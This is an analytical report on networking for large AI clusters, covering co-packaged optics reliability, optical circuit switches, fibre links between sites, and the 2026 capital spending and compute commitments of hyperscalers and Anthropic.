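No switch has enough ports to connect 100,000 GPUs directly, so engineers arrange switches in layers. In a two-layer network, each bottom switch uses half of its k ports for GPUs and the other half for links to the top layer. Each top switch can connect to k bottom switches, so the network holds k × k/2 GPUs. With L layers, the maximum is

hosts = 2 × (k/2)^L

A two-layer network of 128-port switches can therefore connect 2 × 64² = 8,192 GPUs. With 512-port switches, which have four times as many ports, it can connect sixteen times as many GPUs, or 2 × 256² = 131,072. An operator would need a third layer to connect that many with 128-port switches.

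At full bandwidth, each layer of the network adds one link per GPU, and each link has a transceiver at both ends. A three-layer network therefore needs six transceivers per GPU, and a two-layer network needs four. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave the figure of six in 2025, at about $1,000 each, according to Fierce Network. One end of the first link is at the GPU, so a three-layer network needs five switch ports per GPU and a two-layer network needs three.

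Going from three switch layers to two eliminates a third of the transceivers and 40% of the switch ports. Cutting transceiver prices by a third would save as much on optics, but nothing on switches or electricity. In Patel and colleagues' model, this change from three layers to two doubles the power saving from co-packaged optics (CPO) and adds two to four percentage points to the saving on cluster cost, depending on which figure for the three-layer network is right.

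Some of this saving is available without CPO. Nvidia's 512-port CPO switch contains four chips, each able to serve 128 ports of 800 gigabits. Fibres inside the box divide every port among the four chips, so each chip works as a 512-port switch at 200 gigabits. Operators can divide the ports of ordinary switches in a similar way with splitter cables and patch panels, though the cabling is unwieldy. Meta's newest switches have 128 ports of 800 gigabits. Sunkad and Baldonado report that Meta builds larger clusters with a flattened network of several parallel planes.

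Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* gives figures from Lambda, a company that rents out AI computing, that show how many more switches an extra network layer requires. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 switches with 144 ports each, and one of 41,472 GPUs needs 1,440. That is almost seven times as many switches for four times as many GPUs, because two layers of these switches can connect at most 10,368 GPUs, so the larger cluster needs a third layer.

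Lambda calculates that CPO would free 4.4 megawatts in the larger cluster, enough for 3,137 more GPUs. This GPU count is too optimistic because it allows only 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Patel and colleagues' model gives almost 2.2 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the network are included, which would reduce the gain to about 2,000 GPUs, or 5%. Even this smaller gain is more than twice the saving in their model. Lambda counts 3.05 kilowatts saved per switch, although 72 transceivers at 30 watts each would draw only 2.2 kilowatts. Its comparison may include other differences between the switches, such as cooling, or use maximum ratings instead of typical power.

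### Meta's tests

Meta has published the most useful reliability data, from tests of 15 Broadcom Bailly switches. These switches use co-packaged optics (CPO), and each has the equivalent of 128 ports running at 400 gigabits per second. Their optical engines and lasers drew 5.4 watts per 800 gigabits per second, about 65% less than the 15 watts a transceiver draws.

Meta and Broadcom measure the test in port-hours, where one port-hour is one port running for one hour. The first published result, reported in Converge Digest's *Broadcom Validates 1M Flap-Free CPO Port Hours in Meta Testing* (2025), was one million port-hours without a link flap, a brief loss of connection. This is limited evidence of reliability. Fifteen switches, with 1,920 ports in total, reach a million port-hours in about 22 days. The transceivers in Meta's wider fleet average 550,000 hours between failures. At that rate,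 Meta would have expected about two failures in a million port-hours, with roughly a one in six chance of seeing none.

Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours over about 325 days. The average time between failures was 2.6 million hours, nearly five times as long as for transceivers. If that average covers the whole test, there were only about six failures. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 million to 6.8 million hours. Even the lower end is twice the figure for transceivers, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

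In March 2026, Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, reported more than 50 million device-hours on a second phase of co-packaged optics (CPO) systems, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). The early results again favoured CPO, but Alduino said Meta needed longer tests before it could give a firm average time between failures.

Suppliers make larger claims.

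| Source | Switches | Time between failures, compared with transceivers | Power saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tests | Broadcom | About 5 times as long | 65% |
| Nvidia, earlier claim | Nvidia | "10x higher resiliency" | 71% |
| Nvidia, current claim | Nvidia | "15x higher resiliency" | 80% |

The savings in the table are calculated from the power efficiency Nvidia quotes. Nvidia attributes the higher reliability to having fewer parts that can fail. Meta tested different hardware, so its results do not refute these figures, but a count of parts is weaker evidence than a year of measurements. Lumentum's *Reliability Becomes the New Currency* reports more than 100 million device-hours without a failure, but the tests covered only the company's lasers and used elevated stress to speed up ageing.

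### What fewer failures are worth

Lambda estimates that a 128,000-GPU cluster needs about 655,000 transceivers in its switches, according to Converge Digest. That is about five per GPU, as expected for a three-layer network. If each transceiver averaged 550,000 hours between failures, one would fail somewhere in the cluster about every 50 minutes. With an average of 2.6 million hours, one would fail about every four hours.

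Most of these failures need not stop a run, because traffic between racks can usually take another route. Switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model, according to Meta's report, as cited in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026). Preventing four-fifths of those 35 would have reduced total interruptions by about 7%.

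This makes it hard to believe the estimate in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) that the fivefold improvement and fewer flaps would cut the cost of training by about 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 run lost only about 11% of its time to interruptions and repeated work of every kind, so even perfect links could not have saved close to half.

Better links may help more while a cluster is new. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes how dust from construction gets into optical connectors and causes link flaps and errors, just as the owner tries to start the first large run. A big cluster has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, and a significant number do not work at first. But dust can still reach the fibre connectors on CPO switches, and Patel and colleagues ask what dust inside the switch itself would do.

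### One failure, many ports

A technician can replace a failed transceiver in seconds, and only one link is down in the meantime. If an optical engine fails inside a CPO switch, the operator may have to remove the whole switch. That would disconnect 64 ports of 800 gigabits on the model Meta tested.

How often a CPO failure disables the whole switch matters as much as the overall failure rate. Suppose CPO links fail a fifth as often as transceivers and repairs take equally long. A transceiver failure disables one port, while a CPO failure disables either one port or all 64. CPO then loses less capacity than transceivers only if fewer than one in 16 of its failures disables the whole switch. The real threshold is lower because replacing a switch takes longer than replacing a transceiver.

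Alduino said in an earlier talk, which Converge Digest also covered, that Meta had seen no failures it could not repair in 15 million hours. But there were only about six failures in total, and even if one failure in 16 were unrepairable, there would be a two-in-three chance of seeing none among six. Alduino also argued that component failures are the wrong measure, because firmware faults and brief resets can interrupt training too, and said that "what really matters is whether the link stays up". Meta is exploring designs that technicians can repair on site.

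### Shipments in 2026

Patel and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that hyperscalers would be slow to adopt CPO between racks, and so far they have been right. In June, *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported concerns that uneven manufacturing yields would cause further delays. The research firm TrendForce found in July that Nvidia had begun shipping its CPO Ethernet switch to selected partners, while Broadcom was still shipping Bailly in limited numbers. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* lists the constraints as the yield of optical engines and the capacity to make and package the chips.

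The largest deployment came in November. Lambda connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs at its Quebec campus with Nvidia's CPO switches, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*. In Lambda's benchmarks, throughput was the same as with transceivers, while delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across a larger block of racks. The median temperature of the optical parts was 36°C, compared with 51°C for transceivers. Rojas gives no measured failure rate, only Nvidia's claim of up to 15 times higher reliability.

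That gap could close quickly. If the Quebec cluster has about 216 switches, an estimate based on Lambda's table for this size, it will accumulate 15 million port-hours in ten days, which took Meta's 15 switches almost a year. The new data would also come from a working data centre, where temperatures vary more than in a laboratory.

Suppliers are developing alternatives that are easier to repair. Near-packaged optics place the optical engine in a socket on a separate board close to the chip, so that a technician can replace it. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* that analysts expect volume sales until the end of the decade. Linear pluggable optics keep the plug-in module but leave out the DSP. In Patel and colleagues' model, they cut network power by 16%, compared with 23% for CPO, but they are not yet widely used. Optics and Photonics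 News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) describes another option, a denser plug-in module.

### Optical circuit switches

A CPO switch still converts light into electricity, reads where each packet is going and converts the signal back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the light itself without these steps. In the most common type, tiny mirrors reflect the beam from any input fibre to any output fibre. The switch uses very little power and works at any data rate, so it can stay in place when the operator installs faster transceivers. But each input can reach only one output at a time, and moving the mirrors takes tens of milliseconds, according to *Breaking the Duplex Barrier* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

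Google uses these switches in its main data centre network and in its TPU clusters. In the TPU v4 system, 48 of them connect 4,096 chips. Google sets up the connections for each job before the job starts, so it hardly matters that the mirrors move slowly.

Ding and Kataria go further and move the mirrors several times within each training step. Pipeline parallelism and data parallelism need different connections, but their traffic rarely overlaps. Opus, the researchers' control software, reconnects the fibres in the gaps between the two kinds of traffic.

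The researchers calculate that a conventional network for a cluster of Nvidia's B200 GPUs costs about $6,100 per GPU, for about five CPO switch ports at $1,041 each and one transceiver at $879. With Opus, the cost is about $1,900 per GPU, for two optical switch ports at $520 each and the same transceiver. Power falls from about 259 watts per GPU to 17. The conventional network therefore costs 3.2 times as much and uses 15.4 times as much power. For the older H200, whose conventional network also needs a transceiver at every switch port, the ratios are 4.3 and 23.9.

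Slower training can cancel these savings. In simulations with mirrors that switch in 10 milliseconds, a training step took 2.5% longer on 512 B200 GPUs and 11.2% longer on 2,048. If the network is 15% of a cluster's cost, cutting its cost by a factor of 3.2 saves about 10% of the total. Most of that saving would remain at 512 GPUs, but the extra training time would cancel all of it at 2,048.

Larger clusters would need switches that reconfigure faster, because the gaps between kinds of traffic are shorter. In another simulation, the median gap shrank from 187 milliseconds with 2,048 GPUs to 24 milliseconds with 16,384. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to support, because their experts exchange data with many others at once. When nearly 90% of this traffic had to leave the scale-up network, training steps took about 7% longer with switches that reconfigure in half a millisecond and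 22.5% longer with switches that take 10 milliseconds.

In the physical test, on four servers, the light returned within about 200 milliseconds of a change, but the network cards' firmware took about six seconds to restore the link. That delay is too long for an operator to reconfigure the network several times in a training step. Google's approach avoids this problem because it keeps the switches in one arrangement for a whole job.

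### Optics between accelerators

Optics may eventually matter more in the scale-up network, which joins accelerators within a rack. Each GPU in a GB300 rack can send 7,200 gigabits per second over this network, nine times as much as over the scale-out network. All of this traffic travels over copper, which reaches at most two metres at the current speed of 200 gigabits per second per lane. The scale-up network must therefore fit into one or two racks.

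Nvidia has responded by packing more GPUs into each rack. It went from 8 GPUs in one scale-up network to 72, and has shown a design with 144. Denser racks are harder to power, cool and build. Alduino said that going beyond 144 strains the practical limits of copper, and that networks of more than 256 accelerators will probably need optics.

Ordinary transceivers are a poor replacement. Carrying each GPU's 7,200 gigabits per second takes nine 800-gigabit transceivers at each end, or 1,296 for a rack of 72 GPUs. At 16.5 watts each, they would add about 21 kilowatts to the 132 kilowatts that the rack already uses. The same links would draw about 6 kilowatts at Patel and colleagues' estimate for CPO. At Ding and Kataria's price of $879 each, the transceivers would cost more than $1.1 million.

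CPO would still use more power than short copper cables, but it could let many racks share one scale-up network, with far more chips exchanging data at full speed. In training, tensor parallelism and traffic between experts could then span more chips. This would also ease the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, above which moving data between chips starts to waste computing time. CPO saves a few percent of a cluster's cost when used between racks, but using it between accelerators could raise the amount of computing that one run can use efficiently. Patel and colleagues, however, base their case for CPO largely on running finished models.

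Failures would also matter more in a scale-up network. Traffic between racks can usually go around a broken link, but Alduino asked whether a failed CPO port in a scale-up network would disable the whole switch. Operators would have to install spare capacity to cover such losses, which would add to the cost.

Nvidia plans to keep using copper in its Rubin Ultra systems, due in 2027. Patel and colleagues expect it to adopt CPO widely with the next generation, Feynman, and expect hyperscalers to deploy scale-up CPO by the end of the decade. They see the CPO switches now on sale mainly as practice for the larger scale-up market, because the switches give suppliers experience of volume production and operators experience of repairs. AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are working on a common standard for optical links between accelerators, according to The CODEW's *Networking Watch*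 (2026).

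## Contracts and supply for fibre between sites

Links between sites need different equipment from links within a site, and developers often get the fibre from a telecom company. Contracts signed since 2024 suggest that these links cost little compared with the computers they join. Time is a bigger problem, because new long-distance routes take years to build.

### What a long-distance link consists of

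Each fibre normally carries light in one direction, so a two-way link needs a pair, with a coherent transceiver at each end. Patel and colleagues explain that in the usual scheme each symbol is one of 16 combinations of the light's strength and phase, which encodes 4 bits, and that using two polarisations doubles this to 8. The transceiver that Reddy simulated sends 130 billion symbols a second and adds 25% to the data for error correction. At 8 bits per symbol, it carries 130 × 8 / 1.25 = 832 gigabits of data per second, close to the 800 gigabits of the modules now on sale.

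Each transceiver has its own wavelength, and a passive device combines many wavelengths on one fibre. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design puts 64 wavelengths on each fibre pair, which together carry 51 terabits per second. Patel and colleagues describe a system with 152 wavelengths, which would carry 122 terabits per second at 800 gigabits per second each. An operator can start with a few wavelengths and add transceivers as its traffic grows, without laying more fibre.

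Light fades as it travels through fibre, so a long route needs amplifiers about every 80 kilometres. Each amplifier strengthens all the wavelengths on a fibre at once, without converting the light to electricity. On routes of several thousand kilometres, the operator may also have to convert the signal to electricity, clean it up and resend it with a second set of transceivers. But a single wavelength can now travel a long way. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* mentions a 1.2-terabit link over 3,050 kilometres by the telecom company Lumen and the equipment maker Ciena.

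The table applies the prices from the earlier calculation to a single 1,000-kilometre link. Epoch AI's design needs the larger bandwidth when sites exchange gradients at every step, and would need the smaller with Decoupled DiLoCo.

| Part | Price | Cost grows with | 6 petabits per second | 2.5 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trench | $53,314 per km | Distance | $53 million | $53 million |
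| Fibre | $57 per km for each pair | Distance and bandwidth | $7 million | $0.06 million |
| Amplifiers | $500 to $1,000 per km for each pair | Distance and bandwidth | $60 to $120 million | $0.5 to $1 million |
| Transceivers | About $5,000 each | Bandwidth | $77 million | $0.04 million |
| **Total** | | | **$197 to $257 million** | **About $54 million** |

If Epoch AI's guess at the amplifier price is right, the fibre and amplifiers for a full pair cost more than its transceivers on links longer than roughly 600 to 1,150 kilometres. At the smaller bandwidth of four wavelengths, the trench is almost the entire cost, so no developer would dig one when it could lease the wavelengths on an existing route.

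### Delay over long links

Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass. Light travels at 208,188 kilometres per second in ordinary fibre, according to Patel and colleagues, and at about 300,000 in air, so hollow-core fibre cuts travel time by about 31%.

This would hardly help Epoch AI's design. Travel time round the loop would fall from 24 milliseconds to about 17, which saves 0.15% of a 4.8-second step. The benefit is larger if batches have to be small. Travel time alone would stay within 5% of a step for batches as small as about 77 million tokens, down from about 110 million, but that is still above DeepSeek's batch size of 63 million.

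Straighter routes could reduce delay more than hollow-core fibre. In Nvidia's trial, indirect routes and network equipment accounted for about 11 milliseconds of the 21-millisecond round trip, while hollow-core fibre along the same route would have saved at most 6 or 7 milliseconds.

Delay also makes congestion harder for the switches at each end to manage, because a sender can react to congestion at the far end only after a round trip. During a 21-millisecond round trip, an 800-gigabit-per-second port can send 2.1 gigabytes. Either the switches need enough memory to hold data they cannot forward, or the software has to slow the sender before congestion starts.

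Nvidia's MetroX, an early switch sold specifically for linking sites up to 40 kilometres apart, offered two 100-gigabit connections per unit. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no AI lab used it. A hyperscaler can instead link sites less than about 50 kilometres apart by plugging coherent transceivers straight into the switches it already uses.

### Who has bought fibre

Many of these contracts are for dark fibre, which the seller supplies without equipment. The customer attaches its own transceivers and can raise the capacity whenever it likes. The alternative is a lit service, in which the seller runs the equipment and the customer pays for capacity.

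Lumen has published the longest record of sales. Its product, Private Connectivity Fabric, lets customers run private networks on Lumen's fibre. *Lumen launches Private Connectivity Fabric, reaches $5B in AI-related sales* (Matsumoto, 2024) describes the interested customers as mainly hyperscalers. Lumen (2024) expected to receive most of the cash from its first $5 billion of contracts, and to spend most of the money for building the networks, within three to four years.

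The total passed $10 billion in late 2025, when neoclouds had also begun to buy, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*. In February 2026 Lumen (2026) put it at nearly $13 billion and announced that Anthropic had chosen the company to expand its fibre network across North America. By November the total was just over $13.5 billion, including $700 million signed in the third quarter (Narcisi, 2026, *Lumen CEO*). Lumen must therefore have signed very little between February and the end of June.

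In July 2026 Verizon also announced a dark fibre agreement with Google worth more than $1 billion, and its chief executive, Dan Schulman, expected further deals by the end of the year. Verizon will build new routes only where it can't use existing fibre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026). Google already had more than two million miles of its own lit fibre. Smaller builders such as Big Fiber, which raised $250 million, are borrowing to meet the same demand. The analyst Ron Westfall, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026), attributes the demand to limits on the power grid, which push hyperscalers towards several linked campuses.

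None of these contracts proves that the buyer trains one model across sites, because the same fibre can also carry customers' traffic.

### Microsoft's reported $10 billion

In October 2024 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals "north of 10 billion dollars" with fibre companies to connect its data centres. His remark appears in Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*.

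The suppliers' figures do not confirm the $10 billion total. Microsoft (2024) announced in July that it would use Lumen to expand its network. In August, Lumen's *AI Demand Drives $5 Billion in New Business* (2024) gave $5 billion as the total for all customers, with another $7 billion under discussion. Zayo, another large builder of long-distance routes, signed a little over $1 billion of AI-related deals in all of 2024. Even if Microsoft had been the customer for all the signed deals, it would have spent only about $6 billion. To reach $10 billion with these two suppliers, it would also have needed more than half of the deals that Lumen was still negotiating.

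Patel may have been counting other suppliers. His own firm wrote a month earlier that hyperscalers prefer to build their networks themselves, working directly with equipment makers and construction companies. That spending would not show up in Lumen's or Zayo's sales, so his figure is possible but unconfirmed. Even if it is right, it does not prove Windows Central's further suggestion that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across sites.

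### Fibre as a share of the total cost

Lumen's plans give a rough price for fibre under contract. The company had 17 million miles of fibre between cities at the end of 2025, counting each fibre in a cable separately. It plans to have 47 million by the end of 2028 and 58 million by 2031, and says that $2.5 billion of recent contracts support the final 11 million miles. That comes to about $227 per mile of fibre, or $282 per kilometre of fibre pair.

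At this price, 120 fibre pairs round Epoch AI's 4,800-kilometre loop would cost about $163 million, compared with the $289 million that Epoch AI allowed for trenches and fibre. The lower figure is plausible because several customers can share one trench, but it may be misleading because Lumen could be laying fibre that it has not yet sold. If the $2.5 billion paid for only a quarter of the new fibre, the loop would cost $650 million, which is still less than 0.3% of the $240 billion cost of the design's buildings and servers.

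Entirely new routes may cost more than customers have been willing to pay. Lumen's finance chief, Chris Stansbury, said "the economics stink" for building them and that Lumen had walked away from several deals. Lumen is building one, from Seattle to Minneapolis, because a partner it won't name is sharing the project. Zayo calls its own new routes good business, but it plans to sell fibre on them to many customers.

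Developers could afford to pay builders much more. If digging cost ten times what Epoch AI assumed, the trench for the whole loop would cost $2.6 billion, about 1% of the cost of the buildings and servers. Stansbury's complaint is therefore a reason to expect higher prices or shared investment, but only weak evidence that a large developer would go without fibre.

The networks inside Epoch AI's 23 sites would cost $22 to $26 billion at the 15% share in Patel and colleagues' cluster model. That is eight to ten times the corrected cost of the links between the sites. At six transceivers per GPU, the sites would contain about 22 million short-range transceivers, compared with 353,280 long-distance ones.

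Cignal AI put revenue from optical components for networks inside data centres at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That was more than half the total value of the fibre contracts Lumen had announced since August 2024.

### Lasers and glass

Every coherent transceiver needs a tunable laser, which is one of its more expensive parts. Lasers were already in short supply in 2026, and Nvidia has been securing its own supply. On 2 March NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest $2 billion in the laser maker Lumentum. It also committed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Lumentum's products and gained rights to future production capacity. Coherent (2026), a competing manufacturer, announced an agreement with Nvidia that had the same structure and included another $2 billion investment.

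Some reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics suppliers Lumentum, Coherent* (2026), mistakenly count Nvidia's purchase commitments as part of the $4 billion. The Lumentum and Coherent announcements list the investment in addition to the purchases, so Nvidia's total spending will be considerably higher than $4 billion.

Reported values for Nvidia's deal with the glass and fibre maker Corning range from $500 million to $3.2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026) gives the terms from the regulatory filing. Nvidia paid $500 million for the right to as many as 3 million shares at almost no further cost. It can also buy up to 15 million more at $180 each, and the $3.2 billion figure includes the $2.7 billion it would pay for all of them. Across the three suppliers, Nvidia has committed $4.5 billion of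 investment and could raise it to $7.2 billion, not counting any purchases.

These deals will mainly benefit links inside sites. The Corning agreement mostly covers fibre and cabling within a single site, according to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia strikes optical AI infra supply deal with Corning* (2026). Lumentum and Coherent make lasers for co-packaged optics, but they also supply parts to the makers of long-distance equipment. If lasers for both uses are made in the same factories, Nvidia's reserved capacity could leave less for links between sites until production grows.

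Fibre buyers are making long-term commitments as well. Meta has a $6 billion supply contract with Corning, and AT&T signed one for more than $3 billion in September as AI construction tightened supplies (Blackman, 2026, *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*). AT&T needs fibre for its own network, so its contract is better evidence of competition for fibre than of spending on AI. Corning has promised Nvidia that it will raise its US fibre production capacity by more than 50%.

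### How long a new route takes

The best evidence on delivery times comes from 16 routes that Zayo is building with Nvidia as anchor tenant, the customer whose commitment allows construction to start. Zayo says the six entirely new routes total 3,000 miles (about 4,800 kilometres), the same length as Epoch AI's loop. The other ten add fibre along more than 5,000 miles of existing routes.

Zayo had been planning the routes for over two years. It expects to finish the first in 2027 and the last by 2030, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer*. Long routes pass through hundreds of municipalities, and the builder has to get permits and manage many contractors. The largest data centres take less than two years to build, so a developer that chooses remote sites for their power could have its computers ready before the fibre arrives. A new grid connection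 usually takes even longer.

Choosing sites near existing routes avoids much of the wait. Nvidia is also leasing fibre on eight other Zayo routes that already had enough capacity. Of the 24 routes in the deal, only a quarter need a completely new path.

A new route has plenty of capacity once it opens. Zayo's chief executive, Steve Smith, says that popular routes get at least 1,728 fibres, with empty ducts that would allow up to 20,000. At 51 terabits per second per fibre pair, 1,728 fibres could carry 44 petabits per second, seven times what each link in Epoch AI's design needs.

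The wait also depends on how a developer trains its models. Lumen offers wavelengths on some existing routes within 20 business days, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026). Exchanging gradients at every step would take 7,680 wavelengths on each link in Epoch AI's design, far more than such a service could supply. Decoupled DiLoCo would need four, and the earlier example of reinforcement learning at two sites would need a small fraction of one.

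The difference is greatest across oceans, where a new cable often has only 8 to 12 fibre pairs, according to Patel and colleagues. Even a cable with 12 pairs, each carrying 51 terabits per second, would supply about a tenth of the bandwidth that Epoch AI's design needs on each link. One pair could easily carry the traffic for Decoupled DiLoCo.

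## Company accounts: spending, commitments and what a gigawatt must earn

Fibre is a small part of the cost of linked sites, and most of the money goes on chips and buildings. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest US buyers of both (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) had combined capital spending of $556.9 billion, which exceeded their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Their free cash flow was therefore minus $14 billion, compared with plus $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capital spending had not previously exceeded operating cash flow in Ehsan's data, which start in 2011.

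### Spending and free cash flow

The table shows the companies' 2025 spending, taken from their accounts, and their plans for 2026. The plans for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Microsoft's 2025 total includes equipment acquired through leases. Oracle's financial year ends in May.

| Company | Spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
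|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | About $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | About $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion (year to May 2025) | About $50 billion (year to May 2026) |

Without Oracle, planned spending totals as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

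Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, and it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects. To cover the gap and prepare for more spending, it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

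Profit and cash flow differ because of depreciation. A company pays for a chip upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip, starting when the chip is ready for use. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet had capital spending of $132.0 billion in nine months and depreciation of only $22.0 billion. Another $145.3 billion of its assets were still under construction or assembly, so they had not yet reduced profits. If Alphabet writes them off over six years, they will add about $24 billion a year to depreciation.

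Microsoft is in a stronger position. In the same quarter, its operating cash flow of $58 billion covered its capital spending of $39.4 billion. But it expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, and in October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017. Meta's free cash flow has turned negative. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company does not expect it to recover until 2028.

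The five companies have so far freed cash for higher spending mainly by cutting share buybacks. They bought back $13.6 billion of their own shares in nine months, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That saved $68 billion, but ending buybacks entirely would save only another $13.6 billion. Further growth in spending has to come from higher earnings, dividend cuts, new shares or debt.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

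Capital spending covers only what the companies have already paid for. The same five companies had also promised more than $3 trillion in future payments, by Bloomberg's count in October 2026: $1.3 trillion under leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the count in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The table sets these totals beside company figures from Sean and, for the Microsoft and Oracle leases, from 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026).

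| Company | Purchases | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion |
| Microsoft | — | $329 billion (mid-2026) |
| Oracle | — | $260 billion (mid-2026) |
| **Bloomberg's total** | **$1.9 trillion** | **$1.3 trillion** |

The purchases are mostly servers, network equipment, cloud computing and energy, but not all are for AI. Meta's total includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. Bloomberg left out existing debts and leases that had already begun.

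Alphabet and Amazon also count commitments differently. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet reports the maximum under the contract, while Amazon reports the minimum. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, which account for most of the $122 billion difference between its total and its commitments lasting more than a year. Amazon leaves out orders that it can generally cancel. The gap between the two companies' totals therefore overstates how much more Alphabet has committed to spend.

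None of this appears as debt, because under accounting rules a company records a debt only once the other side has delivered. It records a lease on its balance sheet when it gets the use of the building, and a purchase when the goods arrive. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026 on a data centre that opens in 2028, at $1 billion a year. Until 2028, the lease appears only in a footnote, as $15 billion of future payments. When the building opens, the company records a debt equal to the present value of the payments, which at 6% interest is $9.7 billion.

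The footnote can also understate how long a company is likely to pay. Meta's initial lease on its Hyperion campus in Louisiana runs for only four years from 2029, with options to extend it to 20 years, and Meta put its initial commitment at about $12.3 billion. It promised to compensate bondholders if it left early, but it records no debt for this promise because it considers a payment unlikely, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026).

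Alphabet must pay $213 billion of its purchase commitments within 12 months. That is about 70% of the $300 billion it expects its spending to exceed in 2027, so a large part of next year's spending would be hard to cancel even if demand weakened. Oracle's leases are much longer commitments. Most run for 15 to 19 years, and the company warns that their terms may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer left after five years, Oracle would still owe rent for the remaining ten or more.

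### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Many of those customers are AI developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, and an amendment filed a week later give the most detailed public accounts of an AI developer. They show very fast revenue growth and commitments based on continued growth.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
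| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash loss from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

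Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the payment schedule. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It owes about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount, because $213.8 billion falls under contracts that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, but contracts without a fixed price could add $150 to $175 billion.

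Anthropic's payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $210 billion a year, three times its third-quarter rate. That is a smaller increase than the twelvefold rise in revenue in the year to September, but growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Most customers can also cut their use with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, calls the mismatch between the company's payment commitments and its customers' freedom to cut their use the main risk.

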